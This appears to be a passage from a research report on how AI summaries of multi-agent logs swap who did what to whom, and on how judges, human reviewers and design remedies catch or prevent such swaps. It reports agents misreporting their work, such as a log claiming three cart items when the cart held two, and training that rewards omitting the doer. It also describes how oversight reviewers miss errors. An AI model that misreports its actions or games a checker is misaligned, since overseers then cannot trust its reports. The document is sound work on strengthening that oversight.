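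These scores are much higher than those from DIAL-SUMMER, where the best judge had a balanced accuracy of about 73% on speaker misattribution. This may be because Demir and Canbaz created their errors deliberately, so each claim clearly contradicts the decision, whereas the DIAL-SUMMER errors occurred naturally and some were probably debatable. If so, the legal results better indicate how well checkers catch a clear-cut swap of two names.

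Logs may still be harder, since a court decision clearly marks the dissent. Checking a long summary for several kinds of error also takes more work than checking a single short claim.

A judge's own expectations can also make its grading less accurate. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models grade answers to factual questions against an answer key. In some cases they replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one, which the judge was still supposed to follow. On science questions where the wrong answer was chosen at random, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed.

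GPT-5 did far better, dropping only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, and a version of Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning also dropped much less than one without it. A private log won't conflict with any facts a judge learned in training. But the judge may share the summarizer's bias toward describing monitors as blocking AI agents, and a weaker judge might then approve a summary that reversed the roles.

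A judge's reliability also depends on what it can read. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into records of AI agents working with patient files and gave the resulting 416 faulty runs to six judges. The judges were much more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. Showing them the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced their detection of misreported clinical values, already the hardest errors to catch, by 18 percentage points.

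A misreported value, a bit like a misreported name, looks normal until someone compares it with the record. The result suggests giving a judge the log itself without the AI agent's explanation, which may make a false statement more convincing. Ghafouri caught 97% of the inserted errors by combining the judges with a rule-based checker that used the full patient record. An agent log with actor and target fields would allow the same kind of combination.

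### Why most alarms would be false

A checker's sensitivity is the share of inverted statements that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct statements that it passes. Suppose 0.5% of the statements in a set of summaries are inverted, and a checker has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 10,000 statements, 50 are inverted, and the checker flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 correct statements, or about 498. Only 45 of the 543 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

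If *p* is the share of statements that are inverted, the general formula is

share of flags that are right = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

With sensitivity fixed at 90%, it gives these results:

| Statements inverted | 95% specificity | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% | 82% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 95% |

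Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here. If the checker caught every inversion instead of 90% of them, the share of its flags that are real inversions would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of correct statements instead of 5%, that share would rise to 31%.

The legal judges wrongly rejected 2.2% of supported claims on average. If they had the same error rate on summaries in which 0.5% of statements were inverted, and caught 86% of the inversions, about 16% of their flags would point to inversions. Other judges do worse. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 sentences from news and other summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. Some of those disagreements were errors the models missed or mistakes by the annotator. But if Qwen wrongly flagged 10% of correct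 sentences and caught 90% of inversions, only about 4% of its flags would point to inversions. Some of the other flags might still lead a reviewer to a different kind of error.

An organization might accept that only 8% of flags are correct. A reviewer would have to compare 543 statements with the log instead of 10,000, and the inversion rate among the statements that passed would fall from 0.5% to about 0.05%. This works best if each flag points to a particular statement and log line, so a reviewer can check it in seconds. A checker that can only flag whole summaries is far less useful, because at 95% specificity per statement, nearly two thirds of accurate 20-statement summaries would have at least one false alarm.

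A second checker could recheck the flagged statements. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep about 41 of the 45 real inversions and only 25 of the 498 false alarms, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be right. But different models' errors aren't independent. All seven of Demir and Canbaz's judges were wrong about the same eight claims, 0.24% of the total. Independent errors at the models' individual error rates would almost never have produced even one such claim. Two language models with the same biases may well miss the same inversion, so where the log has actor and target fields, a program that checks the statements against them would be a better second checker.

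## Whether human reviewers catch inversions

A reviewer who compares an inverted sentence with the log line it reports will probably see the mistake. But reviewers often don't open the log, and an inversion gives them little reason to. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people catch swapped roles in summaries. The nearest evidence comes from research on how people read sentences, check the work of AI agents, remember events and rate summaries.

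### Misreading a correct sentence

Readers can swap the roles even when a summary is faithful. In 2003 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played people active and passive sentences and asked them to name either the doer or the participant acted on. According to *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember* (Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues, 2019), they answered correctly for 93.5% of the active sentences and 81.5% of the passive ones. Their error rate was about three times as high for passives.

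In an example from Burnsky and Staub's *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*, some people answer that the dog did the biting after "The dog was bitten by the man." Ferreira attributes this to "good-enough" processing. People use quick rules of thumb, such as taking the first participant mentioned as the doer or choosing the more plausible event, and they don't always work through the grammar to correct the result. In "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent," neither agent is the more plausible doer, but a reader who assumes the first one mentioned is the doer will conclude that deploy-agent did the suspending.

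Paolazzi and colleagues dispute this explanation. In four experiments, people read active and passive sentences at their own pace and then answered questions about them. They read the passives faster than the actives. If they had first taken the singer in "The singer was pushed by the guitarist" for the doer and then corrected themselves, they should have slowed down. Except in the first experiment, they still made more mistakes about who did what in the passives, and the size of the gap varied with their working memory. Paolazzi and colleagues conclude that people understand passives well enough but have trouble remembering them.

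Other tests have had mixed results. Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2021) had 120 people read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant," followed by one in which the peasant rides home. Anyone who thought the king had executed the peasant should have had trouble with the second sentence, but the results went against the good-enough account. Burnsky and Staub instead asked people to supply missing words and found signs that some had misread the roles.

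For oversight, it doesn't matter much who is right. A reviewer reads the summary and decides later, often from memory, which AI agent to restrict. If the reviewer mixes up the two names before then, they restrict the wrong agent. The error rate should be lower than in Ferreira's study, though, because a reviewer can reread a written summary.

A reviewer who checks the summary against the log could also miss an inversion by misreading. Suppose the log entry is "deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent" and the summary has "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent." A reviewer who takes the first name in each sentence as the doer will think they match. This is less likely when the two sentences are side by side, since people in Denning and colleagues' study readily rated such pairs as different. A log with an actor field avoids the problem.

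### Sentences that leave out the doer

Agent omission can affect a reviewer's judgement even when everything in the summary is true. In 2010 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky published three studies in which people read about accidents. Some descriptions included a doer, such as a woman igniting a napkin, and others left the doer out and said only that the napkin ignited. Readers of the versions with a doer blamed the person more and wanted them to pay more for the damage. The wording mattered even for a famous incident at the 2004 Super Bowl that participants could watch on video.

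"Deploy-agent was suspended" is slightly different because the passive verb implies that somebody suspended it, whereas a napkin can ignite without anyone's help. "Deploy-agent went offline" is a closer equivalent. It doesn't suggest that anyone else was involved, so a reviewer might look for a software crash.

On the other hand, the people in these studies always knew who was present at the accident. A reviewer who reads only that deploy-agent was suspended may never have heard of build-agent, and so couldn't blame it. The effect on who gets the blame could therefore be larger than in the experiments.

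### Checking an AI agent's work

The most direct evidence on reviewers comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's standard display shows the plan, summaries of groups of actions, and every individual action, and it links the steps to screenshots.

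In the first study, people gave the AI agent several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but was "just gonna trust it."

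A participant who ordered pizza read in the log that the AI agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. The log itself was wrong, so even a careful comparison of the summary with the log would not have revealed the error.

The second study tested three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the AI agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants could always open the full log. They judged whether finished answers were right, and could also say they didn't have enough information.

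| Format | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each format was tested with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. But participants' explanations fit the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the AI agent's process looked reasonable, and participants missed the most errors with the flowchart, which shows little except the process. An inverted summary can also describe a reasonable process.

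For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants used both this and the standard display, with a soft limit of five minutes per task:

| | Standard display | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
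| Average time when the participant caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row aren't in the paper, but its averages imply them. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the standard display. The new interface didn't help them catch any more errors, and they felt more confident when they missed one. The green ticks may partly explain this, because the interface gave a requirement a tick whenever the AI agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't.

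With so few participants, the time saved on catching errors could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant. The failure to catch errors is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all three studies. Participants in the third study also had advantages that a busy reviewer lacks. They knew their job was to judge the answer, and they could use the web freely, so many did the task themselves.

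None of these errors was a role inversion. The tasks involved a single AI agent, and its mistakes were mostly about missing information or unstated assumptions.

### When a summary changes what people remember

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a false summary can change what someone who saw the event remembers. Even a reviewer who saw the event may therefore fail to catch a false summary. They also examined how accurate AI summaries of videos are.

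*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a paper in which ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of two short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the summaries left out the collision, a much larger omission than leaving out only the agent, so their readers would have had no reason to ask who hit whom. The sample was small, with two nearly identical clips and one prompt, and models may do much better with a written log than with video.

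The memory experiment instead tested a false detail. The two clips differed mainly in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Participants watched one clip, came back a day or two later, and read a summary that was either right or wrong about the sign. The researchers made the wrong versions by editing AI summaries. Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% then remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Since there were only two options, the second group did no better than guessing.

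Models were found to omit details, but the damage to memory was found with false details, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to viewers' memory when a summary leaves out the collision. A role inversion is a false detail, so the memory result applies to it more directly. But a road sign is easy to overlook, and people may remember who did what to whom better than they remember a sign.

A summary could distort the memories of people an investigator interviews, though not those of most reviewers, who never saw the events in the log. If an investigator shows Rao a summary and asks whether it is right, Rao's agreement may partly reflect what Rao has just read. A 1978 experiment suggests that asking right after Rao reads the summary makes this worse. According to SmarterArticles, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information damaged memory more when people received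 it just before the test than right after the event.

The researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told the Deccan Herald about an experiment in which people who got misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the true information they had read, and were less confident about what they did remember. The same may happen to a reviewer who reads the log first and a misleading summary afterwards.

A summary may mislead reviewers even if they distrust it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who compared AI summaries with user reviews ranked the summaries lower and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it first, and it influenced some people who had marked it as unhelpful. A safety team that warns reviewers to be sceptical may therefore lower their opinion of a summary without changing their conclusions.

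### Judging a whole summary at once

Strictly, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) provides evidence that raters tend to accept a summary if most of it is true.

Most datasets contain only one human verdict per summary and don't show how the rater reached it. The researchers therefore had five language models judge every sentence separately, and combined the judgements in two ways. The strict method gives a summary the score of its worst sentence, and the lenient one takes the average. If one sentence in three is false, the strict score is 0 and the lenient score is 0.67. They compared both scores with the human verdicts in four datasets.

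The average matched people's verdicts better with every judging model on two of the datasets, and with three of the five models on the other two. This could have been an artefact, because a single false alarm from a model brings the strict score down to 0. The researchers checked a sample of the models' judgements by hand and concluded that the models made too few mistakes to explain the result.

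They also looked for summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries people had called faithful, depending on the dataset. An annotator reviewed some of them and confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The errors included wrong names, distorted events and misattributions, but the paper doesn't count swapped roles. Some errors were stray text from web pages, which a rater might reasonably have ignored.

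This is a problem for tests of automatic checkers, because researchers often rank checkers by their agreement with human verdicts. If reviewers pass summaries that contain isolated errors, a checker that misses an inversion can outrank a stricter one that catches it. A model trained on the same verdicts may learn to be just as lenient. The 96% accuracy rate for Anthropic's summaries could also be too high, since it is based on one human judgement of accuracy per summary.

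People sometimes penalize a summary heavily for a single error, as the raters did when they gave 0 to the summary about the wrong cricketer. But the false name there was the main news. An inversion in the fourteenth sentence of a 20-sentence incident summary is easier to overlook, because the other 19 sentences are true. A reviewer who approves that summary as accurate may mean only that most of it is accurate.

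### When reviewers open the original

The triage view depends on reviewers opening the log, and the three user studies give some idea of how often people do this. In the first, many participants looked only at the final result, or checked the steps only after something in the result seemed wrong. In the second, participants turned to the full log 14 times over roughly 105 judgements, and half never used its text. Participants who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full log first on average, but it came last in overall preference.

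Better links seem to encourage people to look at the log. In the third study, the links led straight from the summary to the relevant steps, and every participant used the log's text at some point. They still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Some checked whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

Inversions should be easier to catch than those errors once a reviewer has the right line open. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks that could not be checked against a single screenshot, whereas line 1 of the example log alone refutes "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent." Their participants also often compared a sentence with a screenshot. The comparison is harder when the evidence is scattered through a long conversation, and Airbnb's annotators missed more than half of the untruthful summaries.

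The bigger obstacle is that people tend to open the original only when something looks wrong. The aquarium price might have seemed odd to a careful reader, but swapping build-agent and deploy-agent produces a sentence that looks no more suspicious than the correct one. Anthropic's procedure has the same weakness.

Suppose a reviewer checks one statement in ten against the log and spots 90% of the inversions among them. If inverted statements look no more suspicious than the rest, the reviewer will catch 9% of all inversions. Spotting every inversion in the checked statements would raise that only to 10%, while checking twice as many statements with the same accuracy would raise it to 18%.

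## Training and design remedies

Reviewers will catch few inversions by spot-checking, so it helps if fewer reach them. Developers can train the summarizer not to swap roles, change how it writes, or correct the summary before anyone reads it. If a log has separate fields for the actor and the target, the safest design is probably to have ordinary code write who did what while the model adds only the connecting prose. Chats and free-text notes lack those fields, so they need other remedies. Researchers have tested most of these remedies for their effect on faithfulness in general, so it isn't clear how much they reduce inversions.

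### Training on swapped sentences

The most direct test on swapped roles used a checker rather than a summarizer. BERT, which accepted every swapped sentence in McCoy and colleagues' test, had learned to accept any sentence whose words all appeared in the source. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to correct this in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from BERT's training data and labelled each new sentence as not following from the original. One pair was "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." They added up to 1,215 such pairs to a training set of several hundred thousand.

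These are BERT's average scores on the kinds of sentence that matter most here:

| Task | No added pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject a direct swap | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Reject "The senators helped the managers" after "The senators were helped by the managers" | 1% | 29% | 13% |
| Accept a correct change from passive to active | 100% | 67% | 67% |

About 400 pairs were enough for a perfect score on direct swaps. BERT also improved on sentence types missing from the added pairs, such as those with relative clauses. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT could already tell subjects from objects and needed only a few examples to start using the difference. They suspect BERT had never learned passives well enough for this to work on them.

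That is a serious gap, because summaries contain many passives. If a log read "deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent", the retrained BERT would probably still accept "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent" most of the time. It would also reject about a third of the correct active versions. Across all the sentences that reused the source's words, mixing passives into the 405 pairs raised the share of true sentences BERT accepted from 77% to 92%, but lowered the share of false ones it rejected from 71% to 64%.

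Such pairs, when built from logs, should also leave out verbs like "met", since "build-agent met deploy-agent" stays true when the names are swapped. AMRFact later trained a summary checker on swapped roles, without a clear benefit.

### Showing a summarizer false summaries

Contrastive training applies a similar idea to the model that writes the summary. It pushes apart the model's internal representations of true and false summaries of the same text. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) made some of its false summaries by replacing a name with another of the same type from the article, such as one town with another. For line 1 of the example log, this might give "Test-agent suspended deploy-agent", a one-sided role error.

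The false summaries of Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *CONFIT*, are closer to inversions because they exchange nouns within a correct summary. "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" could become "Darlene asked Mohit about the test", one of the paper's examples of a "wrong reference". The category also covers misleading pronouns. The researchers trained three small summarizers this way, and annotators checked the results on 100 chats and 20 meetings. These are the shares of summaries with a wrong reference:

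| Model | Chats, before | Chats, after | Meetings, before | Meetings, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 37% | 17% | 35% | 30% |
| Pegasus | 25% | 18% | 35% | 30% |
| T5 | 46% | 13% | 50% | 50% |

The improvement on chats is large, but the swaps may not have caused it. Tang and colleagues mainly credit another part of the training, in which the model had to judge whether two words came from the same speaker. That skill should help a model work out who "I" and "you" refer to in AI agents' transcripts. But those transcripts are more like the meetings, which have four speakers and an average of 289 turns, than the chats, which have about 11 turns. On the meetings, the improvement for BART and Pegasus was one summary in 20.

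Transcripts make false summaries easy to produce because they label the speakers. In a study of dialogue summaries, Wang and colleagues identified speakers by the colon after each name, then swapped the names in a correct summary. They used the false versions to test whether a summarizer gave the true one a higher probability, but the same pairs could be used for training. *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* (2024) trains dialogue summarizers on false summaries. It compares a method that works on the summaries themselves with one that works on the model's internal representations of them.

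### Preference training

Contrastive training may do less for larger models. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) tried a version of CLIFF on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When Llama 2 7B summarized chats, the training raised its AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, only from 80.7 to 81.3 out of 100. When it summarized medical papers, the score fell from 46.9 to 45.6. This version rewrote relations between names instead of swapping the names, so swaps might still help.

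Duong and colleagues propose SCOPE, which trains a summarizer in two stages. They first train it on half of the data, then train it to prefer correct summaries to false ones. They generate each false summary word by word, choosing at random whether the next word comes from the summarizer or from the original model, which can't see the source. The resulting text is fluent but drifts away from the source.

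SCOPE raised Llama 2 7B's scores to 83.7 on the chats and 58.2 on the medical papers. Five people compared 125 pairs of table descriptions and judged SCOPE's description more faithful in 40% of the pairs and the ordinary model's in 15%, with ties in the rest.

None of these tests measured inversions separately, and SCOPE's false summaries probably contain few of them. Developers who want a model to avoid inversions could make their own false summaries that contain them. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* suggests a good method. It trained its best checkers on summaries of altered documents, which were faithful to the altered version but false of the original. For a log, code could swap the actor and target of an event, and a model could summarize the altered log. The summary would be wrong about the real log but would read as naturally as a correct one.

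From line 1 of the example log, the simplest training pair would be:

- **Preferred:** Build-agent suspended deploy-agent.
- **Rejected:** Deploy-agent suspended build-agent.

The training data should also include a version of the log in which deploy-agent suspends build-agent, with the preferred and rejected sentences swapped. Otherwise the model could learn to name build-agent as the one that suspends others without reading the log.

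### How a model could learn not to name the doer

Preference training has a side effect that matters for oversight. SCOPE minimizes this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(true) / *p*₀(true)) − log(*p*(false) / *p*₀(false))])

Here *p* is the probability the model now assigns to a summary, and *p*₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that affects how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss depends only on the gap between the true and false summaries, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the false one's probability drops faster.

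Suppose a model chooses among three sentences about line 1, and training changes their probabilities like this:

| Sentence | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build-agent suspended deploy-agent. | 60% | 30% |
| Deploy-agent suspended build-agent. | 10% | 0.5% |
| Deploy-agent was suspended. | 30% | 69.5% |

With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, so by this measure the training has worked. Inversions have almost disappeared, but the model now names the doer half as often. Its three sentences all describe the same event, but the one it now tends to produce omits the doer, so a reviewer can't tell whom to question.

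It is uncertain whether this would happen in practice. Duong and colleagues found that when the false summaries were too close to what the model would already write, both the true and false summaries became less likely and the model began to repeat itself. With better-chosen false summaries, the probability of the true ones held steady. The trained models also tended to reproduce more of the facts in a table than before, so training doesn't inevitably lead to omissions. But the false summaries didn't swap who did what to whom, and the researchers didn't check whether the models' summaries left out who did something.

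More training pairs could reduce the risk that summaries omit the doer. Where the log names the doer, the pairs should rank "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent" above "Deploy-agent was suspended." Where it doesn't, the preferred sentence should be "Deploy-agent was suspended, but the log doesn't show by whom," so that the model doesn't learn to guess. Developers would still need to measure omissions as well as inversions.

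Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive. The model writes summaries, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Suppose a sentence scores 1 if it names the right doer, 0 if it names the wrong one, and 1 if it names no doer, because the log still supports it. A model that is right about the doer 95% of the time would average 0.95 by naming it and 1 by leaving it out. If omissions scored 0.8, naming the doer would score higher on average whenever the model was more than 80% likely to be right.

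Feedback on individual statements would identify what the model should change, which a single score for the whole summary can't do. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) splits a text into small question-and-answer pairs, such as "Who bought something? Mary", and checks each pair against the source. For 27% of the verbs and other event words examined, the source supported only some of the pairs. Feedback at this level could penalize a wrong participant without penalizing the rest of the sentence.

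For the DeFacto dataset, human annotators explained the errors in summaries, wrote instructions for fixing them and corrected the text. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) compares several editing models on this dataset. One of them, trained on the human corrections, raised the average QAFactEval score from 1.92 to 2.25, while the human corrections scored 2.55. This is evidence for training a model to repair summaries, and similar training might also help a model that writes them.

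### Giving the summarizer a list of facts

Developers can change a model's input instead of retraining it. Cao, Wei and colleagues noticed in *Faithful to the Original* (2017) that a summarizer often treated the words nearest a verb as that verb's subject and object. One news sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed after the UN refugee agency withdrew from a scheme to return refugees to their homes. The summarizer wrote that the Muslims had "postponed" and that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia.

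One remedy is to extract short facts from the sentence, mostly as a subject, a verb and an object, and give these to the summarizer along with the original. In a manual check of one-line summaries of 100 sentences, the number of unfaithful summaries fell from 27 to 6, although the number too incomplete to judge rose from 5 to 7. The summaries also shared more words with human-written ones, so they didn't become less informative overall. But when a sentence produced several long facts, the summarizer sometimes used only one.

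The result is encouraging because many of the errors Cao and colleagues describe involve the wrong subject or object, though they didn't count inversions separately. The summarizer was primitive by today's standards and had to summarize only one sentence. A modern version would put a list of role tuples in the prompt, much as Vineis and colleagues convert a trace into a structured report before a model explains it.

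The fields in a list of extracted events should represent roles instead of grammatical positions. An extractor that puts the grammatical subject first might turn "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent" into (deploy-agent, was suspended by, build-agent). A summarizer that treats the first field as the actor could then reverse who suspended whom, even though the extraction was correct. Labels such as "actor" and "target" would prevent this if the extractor assigns them correctly.

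### Letting code write who did what

Even with a correct list, the model can still swap two names when it writes. Software can fill in the names instead. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. The models inserted a reference to the relevant field in place of each name or number, and software filled in the value. More than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field.

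References to single fields don't rule out inversions. A model could write "TARGET 1 suspended ACTOR 1", and the software would fill in both names correctly but produce a reversed account, "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent". Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the prose around accurate references can still be wrong.

A safer design has code write the whole clause, in four steps:

1. Code reads each log entry into fields for the actor, action, target and any other participants, and gives the entry a number.
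2. The model chooses which events to include and writes the connecting prose, with a placeholder for each event.
3. Code rejects the draft if the connecting prose contains a participant's name, a pronoun or one of the logged actions.
4. Code replaces each placeholder with a clause built from a template, such as "ACTOR suspended TARGET".

For the example log, the model might write, "The incident began when EVENT 1. After EVENT 2, EVENT 3. Then EVENT 4." The reviewer would read, "The incident began when build-agent suspended deploy-agent. After deploy-agent asked Rao for help, Rao reinstated deploy-agent. Then deploy-agent suspended test-agent."

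The model never writes a name, so it can't swap two of them. It can still mislead the reviewer through its choice of events and the words it puts between them. If it leaves out event 3, the reviewer won't know that Rao reinstated deploy-agent. If it writes "EVENT 4 because EVENT 1", it suggests a motive that the log doesn't record. Developers could allow only connecting words about time, such as "then" and "after", and put any judgements about cause in a separate part of the summary.

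Each action needs its own template, and the one for "asked" needs a place for the person asked as well as for the request. The prose will also be repetitive, but that matters little in an incident summary. The main weakness is that the code copies whatever the fields contain. If an AI agent acts through Rao's account, the actor field may name Rao, and the summary will repeat the mistake.

### Correcting a finished summary

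When code can't write the clauses, a model can try to repair them afterwards. Lee and colleagues alternate for up to five rounds between a critic, which scores a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5, and an editor, which rewrites any summary that scores below 5. The same model does both jobs, but in separate sessions, because a single session doing both edited far fewer of the faulty summaries.

In one of their examples, a summary inverted the roles by stating that the football club Leyton Orient had lost to Dagenham & Redbridge, when Leyton Orient had won. The summary still had the wrong winner after the editor's first round of changes, but the second round corrected this. By the end of the fourth round, the summary stated that Dagenham & Redbridge had lost but no longer mentioned Leyton Orient.

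In another example, about a bill on Russian passports, the editor added new errors and the critic approved the result. Two human judges assessed 292 news summaries that GPT-4 had edited in this way. With the best instructions, which asked the editor to identify the faulty passage and the type of error, 203 of the summaries were consistent with the article. Lee and colleagues don't report how many were consistent before editing. In another test, on 100 summaries with slightly different instructions, the average consistency rating rose from 3.47 to 3.73.

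Older models wrote these summaries, which contained many errors. If inversions are rare, the editor will mostly receive summaries without one. The best critic's balanced accuracy was about 75% on one set of news articles and 79% on the other, so it would send many sound summaries to be rewritten, and each rewrite could swap two names. It would be safer to let the editor change only the statement that a checker has flagged, and then compare the new version with the log.

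Repeated editing can also be slow. On DeFacto, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 took 32 hours on four already old graphics processors, while Gemini took three hours on Google's servers. Current hardware would be faster, but running time would still grow with the number of rounds.

### Citing each event

A measure that takes less work is to have the summarizer cite a log line for every statement, as in "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent (line 1)". This makes checking quicker. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to look for wrong numbers in basketball reports, with and without links from each number to its source. People decided about 20% faster with the links and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at finding errors.

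A citation makes an inversion easier to catch but doesn't prevent one. "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent (line 1)" cites the right line but reverses the roles, and a program that only confirms that both names appear in line 1 would approve it. But the citation identifies the event, so a checker can avoid comparing an inverted sentence with the wrong line, as SRLScore did. If line 1 has actor and target fields, code can compare them with the roles in the sentence. If it is free text, a model can compare two short sentences without searching the entire log.

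### Asking who and whom

A checker can also ask two questions about each participant, "Who suspended X?" and "Whom did X suspend?", and compare the answers from the log with the answers from the summary. Suppose a summary inverts line 1 of the example log and gets everything else right:

| Question | Answer from the log | Answer from the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who suspended deploy-agent? | build-agent | not stated |
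| Whom did deploy-agent suspend? | test-agent | build-agent and test-agent |
| Who suspended build-agent? | nobody | deploy-agent |
| Whom did build-agent suspend? | deploy-agent | not stated |

Both questions are necessary because asking only who suspended deploy-agent would get the same answer from this summary as from a faithful one that left out the doer. Asking whom deploy-agent suspended returns build-agent as an extra name, which exposes the error. Code can then label a missing name as an omission and a name in the wrong place as a role error.

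Each question has to name one of the participants. The pairs that Cattan and colleagues use deliberately include only one participant each, which could hide an inversion. "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent" would become "Who suspended something? Deploy-agent" and "What did someone suspend? Build-agent". Line 4 of the log supports the first pair, so only the second would fail. If test-agent had also suspended build-agent, the log would support both pairs and the inversion would pass. Human annotators in the study could see the full summary and might have considered the two pairs together, but a program that checked each pair alone couldn't.

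Asking separate questions worked better for Abtahi and Maksud than having a model make the comparison itself, which is some indirect evidence for this approach. But a model that answers the questions may misread an unusual log entry the same way the summarizer did, and its wrong answer from the log will then match the wrong answer from the summary. Code should therefore answer the questions about the log wherever the log has the necessary fields.

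As with role tuples, each question also needs a time or a line number when similar events repeat.

### Costs and gaps

The remedies differ a good deal in what they cost and where they work:

| Remedy | Evidence on inversions | Main cost | Works without actor and target fields | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on true and false versions | Direct swaps for a checker, mixed categories for summarizers | Training data and access to the model, again for each new model | Yes | Passives, omitted doers |
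| List of facts in the prompt | General faithfulness | One extraction for each log | Yes | Errors by the extractor or the writer |
| Clauses written by code | None for the whole design | A template for each action | No | Wrong fields, omitted events, misleading connections |
| Repeated editing | A single example | Up to five rounds for each summary | Yes | Errors that the critic accepts |
| Citations | General errors only | A few extra words for each statement | Yes, if entries have numbers | Swapped roles beside a correct line number |
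| Paired questions | Indirect | Eight answers for each statement with two participants | Yes | The same misreading of both texts |

A statement with two participants needs four questions, each answered from both the log and the summary. For a summary with 20 such statements, that makes 160 answers, half of them from the log. Citations reduce the reading because the model can check one line instead of the whole log. If the log has the necessary fields, code can produce its half of the answers with very little compute.

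Free-text transcripts are the hardest case because a model has to extract the events before code can write them up. If the model extracts (deploy-agent, suspended, build-agent) from line 1, the templates will repeat the inversion, and checking the summary against the extracted list would miss the error. Any check has to compare the summary with the original transcript, preferably using a different model from the one that extracted the events.

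If each turn in a transcript has a reliable speaker label, code can copy the label and quote the message, as in "deploy-agent wrote: 'I was suspended and I need you to reinstate me.'" The summarizer then doesn't have to replace "I", "you" and "me" with names. Quotations take more space than paraphrases, so quoting suits the few messages that a decision depends on, such as a request, an approval or an accusation. Quoting doesn't help if the label is wrong, as in the Claude Code fault that marked automatic messages as the user's.

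Developers who run their own AI agents can avoid much of this problem by recording who did what to whom when an action happens. The software that carries out a suspension must have the identity of the program to suspend, and it usually has the identity of the program that made the request. It can easily save both in separate fields, so that a model doesn't have to infer them later from a chat, which is the task that causes the inversions.
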